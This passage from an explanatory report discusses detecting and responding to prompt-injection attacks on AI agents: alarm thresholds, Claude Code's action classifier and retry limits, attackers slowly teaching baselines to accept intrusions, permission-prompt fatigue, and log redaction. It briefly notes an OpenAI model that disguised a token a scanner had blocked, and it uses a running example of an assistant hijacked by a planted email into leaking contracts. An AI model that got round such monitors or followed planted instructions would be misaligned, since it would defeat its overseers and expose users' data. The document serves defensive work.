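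Low precision can be acceptable if acting on an alarm costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. Suppose stopping a harmless action costs C, allowing a harmful one costs H, and the chance that a given action is harmful is p. Stopping the action is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C / (C + H). If a mistaken stop costs $1 of an employee's time and a leaked contract would cost $50,000, the company should stop the message whenever the chance of a leak exceeds about 1 in 50,000, so even an alarm with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real is worth acting on.

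This answers the base-rate argument well, but it has two practical difficulties. A company can treat a detector's score as the probability p only after calibrating it to the actual attack rate, which it rarely knows. A mistaken stop can also do more harm as the number of alarms grows, because employees begin to ignore them.

Claude Code uses a rough version of this approach. Its action classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most outside tools. It doesn't check tools that only read files or search text, or edits inside the project, which a developer can review and undo through version control. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Meta is similarly considering running AlignmentCheck only when the stakes are high.

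A baseline of normal behaviour for each agent could also reduce false alarms. Emailing twenty strangers might be normal for a sales agent but very odd for an invoice assistant. The main danger of learning such a baseline, which Axelsson describes, is that an attacker can gradually teach the system to accept an intrusion as normal.

Baselines also go out of date when an agent gets new tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of tools that their detectors had learned. Hiding every name raised the false positive rate of a detector that followed the order of tool calls from 4.5% to 73.7%. Training it with some names hidden kept the rate between 5.3% and 7.0%. A company that adds a tool should therefore recheck its thresholds before relying on the alarms.

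### What to do when an alarm goes off

The table compares possible responses to the invoice attack, assuming the alarm sounds when the assistant tries to send the contracts.

| Response | Effect on the attack | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | The message leaves, but investigators have a record | Storage |
| Alert security staff | The message probably leaves before anyone reads the alert | An analyst's time |
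| Ask the user | The message waits for her answer | An interruption |
| Block the call | The message stays inside, and the agent can continue | A retry or an unfinished task |
| Suspend the agent | If the suspension takes effect first, the message and all later steps stop | All the agent's work stops |
| Revoke its credentials | Later calls that need them fail, including calls from other software | Everything that uses the credentials stops |

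An alert comes too late to stop an action that takes seconds and can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file or paying a stranger. For these actions, the system has to hold the call until a check finishes. Logging may be enough for an edit that version control can reverse. The precision figures from Abbasi and colleagues are for finished sessions, so even a correct alarm would help with the investigation but could not prevent anything in that session.

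Suspending an agent and revoking its credentials are most useful when an attack continues after the first harmful step. They can't recover contracts that have already left the organization. Revoking the credentials also doesn't remove access the attacker has gained separately, such as the access key in AgentTracer's example. If several agents share one account, revoking its credentials stops all of them.

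Blocking a single call is usually the least disruptive way to prevent harm. At a 0.4% false positive rate, a task with 50 checked actions has about an 18% chance of at least one false block, if errors are independent. Ending the task whenever a call is blocked would make the agent frustrating to use. Claude Code instead returns the reason for the block to the agent, with an instruction to find a safer approach, and the agent usually finds one.

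A hijacked agent can try again after a refusal, as OpenAI's model did when it disguised a token that a scanner had blocked. Claude Code therefore stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process.

### Confirmation fatigue

A permission prompt protects the user only if she considers it before answering. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

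To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

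Anthropic published these results while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer would, which may exaggerate the classifier's advantage. But they had little to lose throughout the session, so this does not explain why they became less careful as it went on.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Users paid more attention to larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may just mean that the user preferred another approach.

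A company could therefore ask employees fewer and more specific questions. If a company with 5,000 employees asked them about every alarm in the million-output example, each employee would answer about two false alarms a day and see a real one about every 500 days, after approving about 1,000 harmless requests. A system that held only messages sending private data to an address found in a stranger's email would ask far less often, and could show the employee the address and where it came from.

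### The privacy cost of traces

Most of these remedies require more data about employees. To explain the invoice attack, the company has to store the employee's request, her suppliers' emails and parts of the contracts. A baseline might need weeks of records of her work. This data would be valuable to a thief and could reveal private matters, such as a question she asked the assistant about sick leave.

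*Persona Guardrail* keeps raw prompts and responses out of its routine metrics, which record details such as the decision, the agent's ID and the delay. Its operators may keep a sample of the content for debugging, but they redact or shorten it, restrict access and delete it after a set period. They can tell from the metrics that the system allowed the assistant's message, but not that the recipient's address came from the planted email.

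Redaction can also weaken a detector. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from AlignmentCheck, its AUC on AgentDrift fell from 0.856 to 0.765 with Llama as the auditor. Removing names and digits barely affected another detector, which classified the full text of each session. That result offers limited reassurance because the detector had learned the wording of the templates that generated the sessions.

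For the invoice attack, the most damaging redaction would be to replace every email address with the same word, because the address links the planted email to the outgoing message. A company could instead give each address its own code throughout the logs, so that an investigator could follow the link without reading the address. The log would also need to show whether the address belonged to the company. The codes should depend on a secret key, since otherwise anyone with the logs could compute the codes of likely addresses and look for matches. This method doesn't help when the assistant paraphrases a contract.

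Some checks need very little stored text. The two-flag rule can examine each output as it arrives and record only whether the session has included untrusted content and private data. That is enough to hold the message, but an investigator tracing the attempt to a particular email needs a fuller record. Deleting that record after 30 days protects employees, but if the assistant saved a false address in its memory in January and used it in March, the email that supplied the address would no longer be in the logs.
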